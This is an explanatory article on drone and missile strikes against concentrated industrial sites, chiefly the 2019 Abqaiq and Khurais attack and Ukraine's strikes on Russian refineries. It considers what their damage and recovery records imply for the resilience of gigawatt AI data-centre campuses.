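# Drone and missile strikes on concentrated industrial sites, from Abqaiq to data centres, and what they imply for gigawatt AI campuses

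## Concentrated sites and how strike damage is measured

Drone and missile strikes on concentrated industrial sites are long-range attacks on large fixed plants, such as refineries, gas terminals and, since 2026, data centres. The current series began on 14 September 2019, when drones and missiles hit Saudi Aramco's oil processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*, a briefing written for the US Congress that autumn, estimated that the attack interrupted 5.7 million barrels a day of oil production, about 5% of world supply. Ukraine has since struck more than a dozen Russian refineries. Iran hit oil and gas plants around the Gulf in the spring of 2026, and strikes that year also hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Russia.

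Companies that build AI are concentrating their computing power at ever larger sites, so they have reason to study these attacks. A gigawatt AI campus is a group of data centres on one site that draws about a billion watts, mostly for AI, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most of the evidence on how large sites fare under attack comes from oil and gas. Whether it applies to AI campuses depends on how the two kinds of site work and on what people mean when they report "damage".

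### Why industry gathers in one place

Big plants are cheaper per unit of output than small ones, and for chemical and oil plants the reason is partly geometric. A storage tank starts as flat steel plate. Double its length, width and height and it needs four times as much plate but holds eight times as much, so each litre of capacity takes half the steel. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* explains the same effect with a folded paper cup. Engineers turn it into a rule of thumb for whole plants:

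C₂/C₁ = (Q₂/Q₁)^E

C is the capital cost of each plant, Q is its throughput, and E is an exponent below 1. *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles*, a 2000 article in the trade magazine Process Engineering, says E is usually between 0.6 and 0.75. The Seoul National University lecture *Estimation of Capital Costs* gives a wider range of 0.5 to 0.85, with an average of 0.6. When E is 0.6, a plant with twice the capacity costs about 1.5 times as much.

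The formula also implies that four quarter-size plants would cost about 74% more than one large plant at an exponent of 0.6, and about 41% more at 0.75. These are rough numbers (the Seoul lecture gives an error range of 25 to 50%), but they show why an oil company would want a good reason to build four. One site also needs only one pipeline corridor, one cooling-water supply, one main power connection and one set of skilled staff.

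Data centres probably gain less from geometry, because doubling a server hall mostly means buying a second copy of everything in it. AI computing is concentrated because very large power supplies are hard to get anywhere, and because it helps to keep chips that work on the same problem close together.

Either way, the result is a large, valuable site that cannot move. Its coordinates stay the same for decades, and anyone can find it on commercial satellite images. Hoffmann (2025), in *Missiles*, a teaching unit for an EU course on non-proliferation, notes that most ballistic missiles and land-attack cruise missiles are meant mainly for stationary targets. The defender of such a site is at a disadvantage that has little to do with the quality of its weapons. In *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia's Oil Refining Capacity?*, Sergey Vakulenko (2025), an energy analyst at the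 Carnegie Endowment, points out that Kyiv can redirect its strikes to poorly protected refineries far more easily than Moscow can move its air defences.

### The weapons

A one-way attack drone is a cheap, slow unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia now also builds. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists its speed as about 180 km/h and cites range estimates from 1,000 to 2,500 km. At that speed, a 1,000 km flight takes about five and a half hours.

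Cruise missiles are jet-powered and fly to fixed targets. Most fly somewhat below the speed of sound, covering 1,000 km in little more than an hour, and they carry much larger warheads than drones. Their ranges run from a few hundred kilometres to well over 1,500. They can fly within metres of the ground, which makes them very hard to detect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ballistic vs. Cruise Missiles* (2017). Hoffmann puts modern cruise missiles at well over $1 million each and long-range drones at around $100,000 or less. He adds that the line between the two is blurry, since a drone with a jet engine and better guidance costs nearly as much as a cruise missile.

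A ballistic missile is a rocket that climbs steeply, burns out and falls on its target, travelling at more than five times the speed of sound for part of the flight. Short-range missiles reach up to 1,000 km, and medium-range missiles reach 1,000 to 3,000 km. Both arrive within minutes. Only specialised interceptors can stop them, and these are expensive. *Burn Rate* (Cicurel, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank JINSA, puts the cost of an American Patriot PAC-3 interceptor at about $3.7 million.

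Published prices for the attacking weapons deserve less trust than they usually get. The Shahed is most often said to cost $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* traced the estimates behind such figures and found that they ranged from $20,000 to $80,000, nearly all from early in the war in Ukraine. It used $35,000 in its own calculations. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that Iran pays far less, perhaps $4,000 to $7,000. The lower number came from one unnamed academic in Tehran, and the article concedes that it could not verify it. The higher number is the $35,000 price of an American copy of the Shahed divided by five, because a tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as in Iran. This is weak evidence, since nobody has shown that the ratio for tractors holds for drones.

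Price estimates for ballistic missiles are even less reliable. Cicurel's figures for Iranian types run from $150,000 for the short-range Zolfaghar to $8 million for the Khorramshahr-4. He lists the medium-range Emad at $250,000 and the closely related Ghadr at $5 million, a twentyfold gap that probably reflects poor public data more than any real difference in what Iran pays. The drone estimates are still good enough to give an order of magnitude. Even at $80,000, a Shahed costs a small fraction of the price of a Patriot interceptor and a smaller fraction still of the cost of the plant it targets.

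### Capacity offline and output lost

After a strike, a news report may say that a quarter of a plant's capacity is offline. This need not mean that the plant makes a quarter less. Nameplate capacity is what a plant could process if every unit ran, and few plants run every unit. Some units stand idle in working order and can replace damaged ones, and these are its spare capacity. Others are idle because they are worn out. (For oil production the US Energy Information Administration applies a stricter test, which the Congressional Research Service cites: spare capacity is output that a producer can bring on within 30 days and keep up for 90.)

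A hypothetical plant shows how much difference this makes. It has twenty identical units of 5,000 barrels a day each, for a nameplate capacity of 100,000. Fourteen units are running, so the plant is at 70% of capacity. Four more are spare, and the last two are old and will never run again. Drones wreck five of the running units, a quarter of all the units in the plant.

| Day | What happens | Units running | Barrels a day |
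|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Normal operation | 14 | 70,000 |
| 0 | Five units wrecked; the operator shuts everything down to fight fires | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The undamaged units start again | 9 | 45,000 |
| 6 | The four spare units come on | 13 | 65,000 |
| 20 | Crews patch the least damaged unit | 14 | 70,000 |
| 270 | The last replacement equipment enters service | 14, with four spares again | 70,000 |

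From day 6 the plant is short of a quarter of its nameplate capacity, but its output has fallen only from 70% to 65% of that capacity. If all six idle units had been in working order, output would have returned to 70% once they were running.

The table also gives three measures of recovery time. Restart time, from the strike until the site produces anything again, is two days. Output recovery, from the strike until production returns to its earlier level by any means, is twenty days. Full repair, from the strike until crews have mended or replaced the damaged equipment, is nine months. All three are correct, but an owner trying to calm customers will tend to quote the restart time, while an attacker claiming success will prefer the full repair time. Reports that a site is "back" often mean only that some production has resumed. Khurais restored 30% of its production within 24 hours of the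 2019 attack, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the choice of measure. In the example, the plant loses 310,000 barrels of production over the twenty days, a little more than four days of normal output. Multiplying "a quarter of capacity" by nine months would give 6.75 million barrels, about 22 times the actual loss.

Full repair still matters because between day 20 and day 270 the plant produces as much as it did before the strike but has no spare units. A second strike of the same size in those months would cut output by the full 25 points, and it would stay there until crews had made some repairs.

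The 70% in the example is realistic, since Abqaiq was running at about 4.9 million barrels a day before the attack, against a maximum of 7 million. The same confusion arose at national scale in the autumn of 2025, when news outlets reported that Ukrainian drones had knocked out 38% of Russia's refining capacity. Vakulenko explained that the sixteen refineries hit in August and September had a combined nameplate capacity of 123 million tons a year, out of a Russian total of 327 million. The 38% was therefore a ceiling, and would have been the true loss only if each refinery had been running at full capacity, had lost all of that capacity, and had repaired nothing since.

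Russian refining fell by much less than a 38% loss of capacity would suggest. Russia refines at most about 270 million tons of oil a year, so a good part of its capacity always stands idle. Vakulenko says at least 22% is idle, though his own tonnages give about 17%. Industry analysts estimated that refineries were processing just under 5 million barrels a day, whereas a 38% loss of capacity would have left about 4 million. The analysts' figure is less than a tenth below the usual 270 million tons a year, or about 5.4 million barrels a day.

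Lost output also depends on which units a strike takes out. Refineries begin with primary distillation, which splits crude oil into the fractions that all later units depend on. Russian refineries tend to have more primary distillation capacity than their later units can use. Vakulenko therefore estimates that losing one of two identical distillation columns would cut a refinery's gasoline output by about 30%, not the 50% suggested by simply counting columns. Such a count can also understate the loss. In a plant where everything passes through one step that has no spare, losing a small share of the equipment can stop a large share of the output.

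### Inside an AI campus

Applying these measures to an AI campus requires knowing its parts. Electricity arrives from the public grid over high-voltage lines and enters a substation, a yard of transformers and switches that lowers the voltage for the buildings. Some campuses also generate power on site, commonly with gas turbines, when the grid cannot supply enough power soon enough. Backup power usually comes from batteries, which take over at once and last for minutes, and diesel generators, which then start up and can run as long as they have fuel. Operators do not always back up the whole load.

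Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. In the newest halls, pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat to the air. The server halls hold racks of accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do most of the AI computation. If each accelerator uses about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt powers roughly half a million of them. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, and optical fibre connects the racks, the halls and the outside world.

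The halls work in parallel, much like the twenty units of the hypothetical plant. Designs differ a good deal in whether power, cooling and network connections each serve one hall or many.

The campus can train new models or use existing ones to answer users, which is called serving. In training, thousands of accelerators or many more work in step on a single calculation, constantly exchanging results. If some of them drop out, the run normally stops. It can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, once enough accelerators are available there or elsewhere. In serving, each request occupies only a few accelerators for a short time, so an operator can send it to any site that has a copy of the model and spare capacity.

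A strike would therefore delay a training run, and users would have slower service or none until other sites took over the load. Aramco used stored oil to meet its export commitments after Abqaiq, but an AI company cannot stockpile answers to questions that users have not asked yet. It can, however, keep copies of its checkpoint files on several continents.

Cloud companies already plan for the loss of whole buildings, mainly by using availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres in a cloud region, built to keep running if another zone fails. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each zone its own generators and cooling equipment and designs the zones to draw on independent substations, according to its *Availability Zones*. A region's zones lie up to about 100 km apart, close enough for customers to keep synchronised copies of their data in several zones. Microsoft describes its zones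 similarly and warns that a single data centre does not offer this protection by itself.

AWS says this separation should guard against shared failures of utility power, water or fibre, and against earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. Its list does not include war. A hundred kilometres is a sensible distance for limiting flood damage, but a weapon with a range of a thousand kilometres or more can easily cover it, so the zones help against deliberate attack only if the attacker does not hit several of them. Customers also benefit only if they have paid to run in more than one zone. A gigawatt AI campus puts its capacity on one site, so it is closer to a single zone than to a region.

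Some of the oil and gas plants that were attacked were producing normally again within weeks, while others were not. The possible explanations are mostly mundane, such as idle units, product in tanks, replacement parts already on the shelf and the time before the next strike. To apply this record to a gigawatt AI campus, we need to know which features made recovery fast or slow after each attack since 2019, and whether the campus shares them.

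## September 2019: the attack on Abqaiq and Khurais and the repair

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, restored its normal output eleven days after drones and missiles hit Abqaiq and Khurais. A month later, two of the towers at Abqaiq were still in scaffolding. The attack is unusually well documented because inspectors from a United Nations panel visited both plants within a week, and because Aramco was preparing its first public share sale and had to describe the damage to investors.

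### What Abqaiq does

Crude oil comes out of the ground with gas dissolved in it. Plants near the wells remove most of the gas, but the oil still contains some, along with hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. Tankers cannot safely carry this oil because gas would keep boiling off during the voyage. At Abqaiq, wide round tanks called separators let more of the gas escape, and tall towers then heat the oil to drive off the rest, a step called stabilisation. CSIS's *Attack on Saudi Oil Infrastructure*, a commentary from the week of the strike, describes Abqaiq as the largest stabilisation plant in the world, with 18 towers.

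Abqaiq processed about half of Saudi Arabia's crude. Craig, in *A primer on the Saudi Aramco IPO*, takes the figure of 50% from the share prospectus that Aramco published in November 2019. Before the attack, Abqaiq was processing 4.9 million barrels a day out of a national output of 9.8 million, which fits that figure. Its share was so large mainly because of the size of the Ghawar oilfield, which can produce 3.8 million barrels a day and sends crude to Abqaiq. Shaybah, a field near the border with the United Arab Emirates with a capacity of 1 million, also sends crude there. Saudi Arabia has other processing plants at Ras Tanura, Qatif and elsewhere, but larger plants process oil at a lower cost per barrel, so there was presumably little commercial reason to split Ghawar's oil among several.

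Khurais, the second target, is a separate field that can produce about 1.45 million barrels a day. It stabilises its own oil on site.

### The morning of 14 September

The first missile hit Khurais at 3.31 on a Saturday morning. Drones began hitting Abqaiq ten minutes later, and by 3.50 the attack was over at both places. These timings come from the United Nations' *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2020). The panel monitors the UN arms embargo on Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been at war with Saudi Arabia since 2015.

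The panel counted 25 weapons but thought the true number was higher, since some had probably failed on the way without leaving a trace. Eighteen one-way attack drones hit Abqaiq and four cruise missiles hit Khurais. Three more cruise missiles came down in the desert, at least some of them probably bound for Abqaiq. According to Saudi Aramco's *Announcement of Intention to Float on Tadawul* (2019), crews put out the fires in about seven hours and nobody was hurt.

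Accounts of the damage at Abqaiq differ. The Houthis, who claimed the attack, said it involved ten drones. Bloomberg counted 16 strikes, five on the towers and 11 on the separators, and the Congressional Research Service repeated that count. The United Nations panel found at least 18 hits. It saw damage on nine of the 11 separator tanks, three of them hit twice, which leaves about six hits for the towers. CSIS, working from satellite images and early reports, counted at least five damaged towers but noted that Aramco might have shut one of them only as a precaution. McQue (2020), reporting for S&P Global a year later, quoted Bob McNally of the consultancy Rapidan Energy as saying that the attackers punctured seven tanks and destroyed three towers.

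Most of the disagreement arises because people were counting different things. A drone can hit a tank without puncturing it, and a tower can burn and still be repairable. The panel is the best source for the number of hits because its members inspected the plant on foot. McNally gave no source for his numbers, but his are the relevant ones for estimating how long the repairs would take. There is less disagreement about Khurais, where the panel found damage to four of the five towers.

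Saudi output fell from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million, a loss of 5.7 million, or 58%. Aramco told investors that the reduction was about 54%, which would be 5.3 million barrels a day on the same base, but it did not say what base it had used.

Whichever figure is right, most of the lost production came from the shutdown. Part of Abqaiq was undamaged, yet the two sites together lost output equal to most of their combined capacity. Four weeks earlier, after drones started a fire at Aramco's Shaybah plant, staff stopped the flow of raw material, released the pressure, switched off the equipment and checked for damage before restarting anything. Staff at Abqaiq presumably did much the same. The shutdown also cut off about 2 billion cubic feet a day of the gas produced with the oil, so some Saudi power stations had to burn crude instead.

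### Why the air defences did not stop it

The panel saw short-range air defence batteries near Abqaiq when it visited in September, about a week after the attack. Some of them may have arrived after the attack, although the panel wrote as if they had been there all along. It found no sign that they had responded, and wrote that the weapons struck "without detection or interference". On the published record, none of the 25 known weapons was intercepted. At least 22 got through, and the other three seem to have crashed on their own.

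The panel's explanation is that nobody in Riyadh seriously expected an attack there. Both plants lie 1,000 km or more from Houthi territory, near or beyond the reach of any weapon the Houthis were known to have. This is only half convincing, because the August attack on Shaybah had also crossed more than 1,000 km. Aramco put the repair bill there at $28 million and restarted one production line within two weeks. In May, drones of the type that later hit Abqaiq had struck two pumping stations on the pipeline that carries Saudi crude west to the Red Sea. The Saudi government therefore knew by mid-August that distance no longer protected its eastern oilfields. Four weeks gave it little time to buy and place short-range defences, but enough to put crews on alert.

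Saudi Arabia's main long-range defence was also the wrong kind for this attack. It was Patriot, an American system designed to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot can destroy a cruise missile or a drone if its radar detects it in time, but a ground radar cannot detect targets below the horizon, so low-flying weapons appear late. A ballistic missile falls from a great height and is visible from much further away. The Houthis had been firing ballistic missiles at Saudi cities, and Patriot was a sensible purchase against those.

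The direction of the attack may also have mattered. A Patriot radar of that generation watches a sector of the sky, so a commander with a limited number of batteries must choose which way each one faces. The known threat lay to the south, in Yemen, but the weapons arrived from a northerly direction. How much this mattered can only be inferred, because the panel did not record whether any Patriot battery was within reach of either plant, or which way it was pointing.

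None of this explains why the short-range batteries, if they were there, did not fire. Such a battery covers only a small area, and a crew that expects nothing at 3.40 in the morning has very little time to recognise a target and get permission to fire. McNally concluded that neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States had prepared to defend the plant against drones or cruise missiles. Within a week, Washington announced that it would send more troops and speed up arms deliveries to the Gulf.

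### Who launched it

The Houthis claimed the attack within hours. A spokesman said that they had sent ten drones, with support from sympathisers inside Saudi Arabia. American officials, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, blamed Iran the same day, and Iran denied it. President Trump then suggested that his government had not definitely identified the attackers. The Saudis said that the weapons were Iranian but hesitated to say that Iran had fired them. The risk-analysis firm RANE's *Riyadh Delivers a Rosy Forecast for Restored Oil Production* (2019) attributed this to fear that an American counterstrike would bring more attacks on Saudi oil. By October Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, had "no doubt" that Iran was behind the attack, according to TankTerminals' *Saudi Aramco Says Full Oil Production Capacity will Return*.

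The United Nations panel approached the question through fuel. It estimated how far each weapon could fly with a simple formula:

range = (fuel capacity ÷ fuel burned per hour) × airspeed

The panel based its estimate of the drone's range on a 25-litre tank and fuel consumption of 8.2 litres an hour, which give about three hours of flight, or 540 to 630 km at 180 to 210 km/h. One government told the panel of a second, ten-litre tank, which would raise the range to between 760 and 900 km, but the panel found no trace of it in the debris. The panel estimated the cruise missile's range at about 800 km. Abqaiq is roughly 1,200 km from Houthi territory and Khurais roughly 1,000 km, so neither weapon could have reached either site from Yemen.

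The panel called these estimates very rough, and those for the drones depend heavily on the size of the tank. Another report from a member state put the drone's fuel at 60 litres, but the panel rejected this figure because it did not think the fuselage could hold that much. With 60 litres, the panel's formula would give a range of 1,300 to 1,500 km, enough to reach Abqaiq from Yemen. The estimate for the cruise missiles is firmer, since the panel could measure the fuel tanks on recovered parts and on an identical missile that the US Navy had seized at sea. A missile would need a range a quarter longer than the panel's estimate to reach Khurais from Yemen, and several governments had put the range lower still, at about 700 km.

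A flight from Yemen would have needed a long detour, and still more fuel, to approach from the north. The Houthi account also fits the debris badly. The Houthis said they used ten drones, but the panel found 18. At a second press conference, their spokesman described a new type of drone that released four bombs, but the Houthis had not shown this drone to anyone by the time the panel finished its report. The panel concluded that the Houthis did not launch the attack. In theory they could have launched it from inside Saudi Arabia, from another country or from a ship, but the panel thought this highly unlikely.

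The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen did not say who carried out the attack. The US State Department claimed the panel's report as support for its own view, which it said France, Germany and Britain shared, that Iran was responsible (Iran Watch, *Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report*, 2020). In June 2020 the UN Secretariat assessed both the cruise missiles and the drones as being of Iranian origin (United Nations, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*, 2020). Its evidence included parts of the missiles' fuel system that a manufacturer had exported to Iran in March 2018, and an ignition coil from the debris that had gone to Iran in 2016. The Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, reported that Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that the United States had pressed the Secretariat into relying on forged documents.

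The weapons' Iranian manufacture does not show who fired them, because the panel believed that the Houthis had used the same types from Yemen in other attacks that year. The argument that Iran launched them is that the Houthis probably could not have done it, and no other candidate had both the weapons and a motive. That inference is reasonable and probably correct. But Saudi Arabia had moved the debris to Riyadh before the panel arrived, and in its investigations that year the panel asked repeatedly, without success, to examine items such as flight recorders and guidance systems, which might have shown where the flights began.

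### The forecasts and what happened

On 17 September, three days after the attack, Nasser and the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, held a news conference in Jeddah. According to Saudi Aramco's summary, *Aramco CEO*, Nasser promised to restore the lost production capacity by the end of September. The minister expected national capacity to reach 11 million barrels a day by then and the full 12 million by the end of November. But Bjørnar Tonhaugen of Rystad Energy, a Norwegian consultancy, warned clients of a "clear risk of a slower restart", the Journal of Petroleum Technology reported. The Congressional Research Service noted that some Saudi officials expected the work to take longer.

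The next seven weeks can be pieced together from Aramco's statements, S&P Global Platts' *Aramco may restore full Saudi crude production capacity earlier than end-Nov target* (2019), The Express Tribune's *Saudi has restored oil output after attacks, says energy minister* (2019) and two accounts that relied less on the company. DiPaola's Bloomberg report *Saudi Aramco Says Damage From Drone Attacks That Plunged World Oil Market* (2019) described a press tour of the plants, and Craig's employer, the satellite-data firm Ursa, observed the plants from orbit.

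| Date in 2019 | Day | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 0 | Output falls from 9.8 million to 4.1 million barrels a day | United Nations |
| 15 September | 1 | Khurais restarts | S&P Global Platts |
| 16 September | 2 | Part of Abqaiq restarts | S&P Global Platts |
| 17 September | 3 | Officials say half of the lost output is back; Abqaiq handles 2 million barrels a day | CSIS, Journal of Petroleum Technology |
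| 25 September | 11 | Output returns to its level before the attack | Saudi Aramco |
| 3 October | 19 | Energy minister puts national capacity at 11.3 million barrels a day, against 12 million before | The Express Tribune |
| 12 October | 28 | Reporters see repaired separator tanks at work and several charred towers in scaffolding | DiPaola |
| 25 October | 41 | Satellite image shows scaffolding and cranes at two towers | Craig |
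| 3 November | 50 | Aramco is still working to restore both plants fully and gives no completion date | Saudi Aramco |

Restarting therefore took one day at Khurais and two at Abqaiq, and full repair took more than fifty. Output recovered in eleven days, a few days earlier than officials had predicted, and Rystad's warning proved too pessimistic. In October Nasser thought Aramco might also reach the full 12 million barrels a day before the end of November.

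If output rose in a straight line between the dates in the table, Saudi Arabia lost roughly 24 million barrels, or about two and a half days of normal production. That is about a twelfth of the 285 million barrels it would have lost if the headline cut of 5.7 million barrels a day had lasted all fifty days to 3 November.

The account of the recovery came mainly from Aramco, which was about to sell its shares, so there is some reason to be wary of it. Aramco could bring national output back to 9.9 million barrels a day by pumping more from undamaged fields, and it told investors that it had done so. The national total alone is therefore weak evidence of Abqaiq's recovery. *Saudi Aramco Restores Oil Output Earlier than Expected*, a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, provides better evidence. It cites three people briefed on the company's operations, who put Abqaiq at about 4.9 million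 barrels a day, the same as before the attack, and Khurais at 1.3 million. Their figures were still Aramco's own, though they were not speaking for its press office.

Richard Mallinson, an analyst at the consultancy Energy Aspects, told DiPaola he wondered whether the repaired units were removing all the impurities, and whether Aramco had been pumping some oil straight into storage to treat it later. Nobody seems to have settled this. If his suspicions were right, the export figures would not change much, but the plant would have recovered more slowly than the oil supply. Repairs also lagged at Khurais, where, according to OER Live's *Aramco showcases major recovery post oil attack within a month*, one tower was still a charred wreck in October and Aramco claimed that the site could run at full capacity only "for limited periods".

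Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed at $60.22 a barrel on the Friday before the attack and $69.02 on the Monday after it. By 11 October it was back at $60.51. The fall reflected both traders' trust in what Aramco said about the repairs and their expectation that oil would be plentiful the following year.

### Why output came back so quickly

Idle equipment is the best documented reason. Abqaiq had been running at 70% of capacity, and company officials told reporters that they had switched to its idle units. If McNally was right that the attack destroyed three of the 18 towers, and if the towers are all about the same size, the other 15 could process about 5.8 million barrels a day, more than the plant had been handling. He also said the plant could run its other towers beyond their normal operating limits.

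Saudi Arabia had this reserve partly by luck, because it was producing less than it could while OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, held back output to support prices. But Aramco also keeps spare capacity on purpose, for commercial reasons. It told investors that it earned about $35.5 billion between 2013 and 2018 by using that capacity to sell more oil than planned. Few owners of large plants earn that much from spare capacity.

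Most of the separator tanks had been hit, so they needed a different remedy. Weapons had pierced the steel, although CSIS had initially seen only dents in satellite images and no sign of penetration. Reporters who visited a week after the attack saw gaping holes, and in November the UN panel examined drone parts covered in oil, which suggests that they had been inside the tanks. The tanks were punctured rather than torn open, so crews saved time by patching them and putting them back into service. McNally credited the attackers' poor aim, whereas the panel was struck by how precise the hits were. Both may have a point, because a weapon can hit its intended spot and still do less damage than the attackers hoped.

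Several reports mention contractors who worked around the clock, and McQue describes an army of engineers from abroad. There is no reason to doubt this, but none of the reports says how many people came or how much they sped up the repair. With its income, Aramco could afford almost any number of welders, and a share sale weeks away gave it a strong reason to hire them.

The role of spare parts is less clear. Aramco did not mention them in the lists of measures it gave to investors and reporters. A company this size would probably keep replacement pipes, valves and steel plate in its warehouses, which would help explain how crews patched the tanks in days. Some towers were still black four weeks later, which suggests that any stock did not include the largest pieces.

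Aramco also relied on stored oil to keep tankers full while the plant was down. Saudi stocks fell by 15% in the two weeks to 26 September, according to Ursa's measurements, and Aramco drew on tanks it used in Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and Japan. The attack had hit the lighter grades of crude hardest, so the company offered some customers medium or heavy oil instead. It also cut back its own refineries and bought fuel abroad for the domestic market. The refinery cuts freed about 1 million barrels a day for export, according to Vandana Hari, an oil analyst in Singapore whom McQue interviewed. Aramco says that it missed no international shipment, while Hari says that it postponed some deliveries and that refiners had to scramble. Both statements can be true if a late shipment does not count as a missed one.

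The last condition was that nobody attacked again, because the repairs had used up the reserve that made them possible. RANE warned in the first week that another strike on Abqaiq would do far more harm, since the first had already greatly reduced the site's redundancy. Exports continued, but Saudi Arabia's spare production capacity fell by over a third, from 2.2 million barrels a day before the attack to about 1.4 million in early October.

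No second strike came, though the reason is less clear. Within a week of the strike, the Houthis announced that they would stop attacking Saudi Arabia, and the UN panel judged that both sides broadly kept to the ceasefire. The United Nations (2021) reported that Houthi strikes on Saudi territory resumed only in February 2020. If Iran launched the September attack, though, a Houthi ceasefire does not explain why Iran stopped as well. Iran may have thought that one demonstration was enough, or it may have been deterred by the American reinforcements. Aramco had months to make repairs without interruption, as its schedule had assumed.

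### A year later

The analysts McQue interviewed in October 2020 were impressed by the repair but uneasy about nearly everything else. McNally assumed that Aramco had improved its defences, since it would be "almost unthinkable" not to, but he still considered Abqaiq vulnerable. The UN panel's findings for 2020 gave some support to both views. The panel reported that Saudi forces had foiled most Houthi attacks that year without significant damage, but it still regarded the Houthis' ability to strike at long range as a threat to the region. Mallinson had pointed out in 2019 that the attackers had faced no consequences, which made another attempt more likely. Strikes hit Saudi oil plants again in the spring of 2026.

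Hari complained that customers still did not know what Saudi Arabia had done to prevent another attack. She doubted that it could prevent one if it had not established who had attacked and how they had been so accurate. Aramco answered such worries by pointing to its emergency response and business continuity plans, which had worked very well in 2019 but start only after a site has been hit.

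## 2022 to 2025: Ukraine's drones reach Russian refineries and repairs keep pace

Ukraine's drones kept returning to the same refineries, so Russian refiners usually had only weeks to make repairs, whereas Aramco had months to repair Abqaiq without another attack. Between January and early October 2025, drones hit 21 of Russia's 38 large refineries, according to *The Significant Economic and Military Impacts of Ukraine’s Strikes*, a briefing from the London think tank BISI. Russia still refined only about 2% less oil in 2025 than in 2024, despite a claim around early October that drones had knocked out 38% of its refining capacity.

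### Three years of strikes

A drone first hit a Russian refinery in June 2022, at Novoshakhtinsk, near the Ukrainian border. Attacks remained occasional until January 2024, when Ukraine began a systematic campaign. *Why Ukraine Should Keep Striking Russian Oil Refineries* (Liebreich, Myllyvirta and Winter-Levy, 2024) describes strikes on four refineries in two days that March, and one in April on Russia's third-largest refinery, in Tatarstan, about 1,300 km away. By mid-April, Fortune (2024) had counted 14 large refineries and two smaller plants among the year's targets. The Insider's *Refineries in the crosshairs* later counted only 24 attacks on 15 plants in all of 2024, nearly half of them within 500 km of Ukraine. Such counts depend heavily on which reports the counter accepts.

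Liebreich and his co-authors wanted the strikes to continue, but Vakulenko, replying in the Carnegie Endowment's *What is the Real Cost and Benefit of Ukrainian Attacks* (2024), was unimpressed by the results so far. The drones carried between 5 and 50 kg of explosives, enough to damage the equipment they hit but not to destroy it or damage nearby equipment. News reports suggested many refineries had their damaged units running again after two to three weeks. Russian refining fell from 5.5 million barrels a day in January 2024 to 5.2 million in April, and Russia could export the difference as crude. Vakulenko put the cost of exporting it at up to $15 a barrel, or $135 million for the month, less than 1% of what Russia earned from oil exports.

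He also recalled that Allied bombers dropped more than 200,000 tons of bombs on German-held refineries in the year from May 1944. Only about 2.5% landed on the plants, and after the initial shock German fuel production settled at about 40% of its earlier level. Russia refined 267 million tons of oil in 2024, only 3% less than in 2023, which supports his argument.

Ukraine's 2025 campaign was heavier. The Insider counted at least 18 successful attacks on 11 oil, gas and petrochemical plants between January and March. Ukraine then paused from April to June under a US-brokered moratorium on energy strikes. From early August to mid-November it launched at least 58 attacks on Russian energy facilities, some up to 2,000 km inside Russia, according to Reuters data in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Strikes Take 20% of Russia’s Oil Refining Offline*.

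It is less certain how many of these were on refineries. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Launches Record Number of Strikes on Russian Oil Refineries in November* (2025) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 14 that month, including one at Orsk, 1,400 km from Ukraine. Bloomberg's full-year count was 81 attacks on refineries, and the busiest month was August, also with 14, so there were at most 56 from August to November. benborges.xyz's *A Marathon, Not a Sprint* (2026) gives "more than 60" successful strikes on refineries for the same four months, so it probably included some depots or terminals.

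Warheads had grown too. The most common long-range drone of the new wave, the Ukrainian FP-1, can carry up to 120 kg and fly about 1,500 km, according to The Insider. Russia's defence minister claimed that his air defences were 97% effective, but enough drones got through to start fires somewhere almost every other day. The increased frequency of attacks probably mattered most to plant managers. In 2024, only refineries near the border faced regular attacks. In August and September 2025, drones hit the Volgograd refinery four times and Novokuibyshevsk three times.

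### What a refinery does, and what is slow to mend

Crude oil reaches a refinery by pipeline and goes into storage tanks. Pumps send it through a desalter, which removes salt and water, and then a furnace, which heats it to roughly 350°C. The hot oil enters the primary distillation column, a tall tower in which vapours rise, cool and condense at different heights. Naphtha, the light liquid from which refiners make gasoline, comes off near the top, with kerosene and diesel below it. A thick residue collects at the bottom. Many plants distil the residue again under a partial vacuum, which lets more of it boil without burning.

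The fractions need further processing before they can be sold as fuel. Cracking units use a hot catalyst, and in some designs high-pressure hydrogen, to break the long molecules of the heavy fractions into shorter ones that can become gasoline or diesel. Isomerisation and reforming units rearrange naphtha molecules so that the fuel does not ignite too early in an engine. Hydrotreating units use hydrogen to remove sulphur. The operator then blends the products to meet a fuel standard and stores them in another set of tanks until they leave by pipeline, train or ship.

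Losing a storage tank usually affects production less than other damage does, because a refinery or terminal has many tanks and can use the others while the owner clears away the wreck. *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026) reports that strikes on the Baltic export terminal at Ust-Luga in spring 2026 damaged 16 of its 54 tanks, five severely. Shipments from Russia's western ports halved for two weeks, but in the second half of April they were above the average of the previous three years. Replacing a burnt-out tank takes much longer than that, so output recovers long before the damage is fully repaired.

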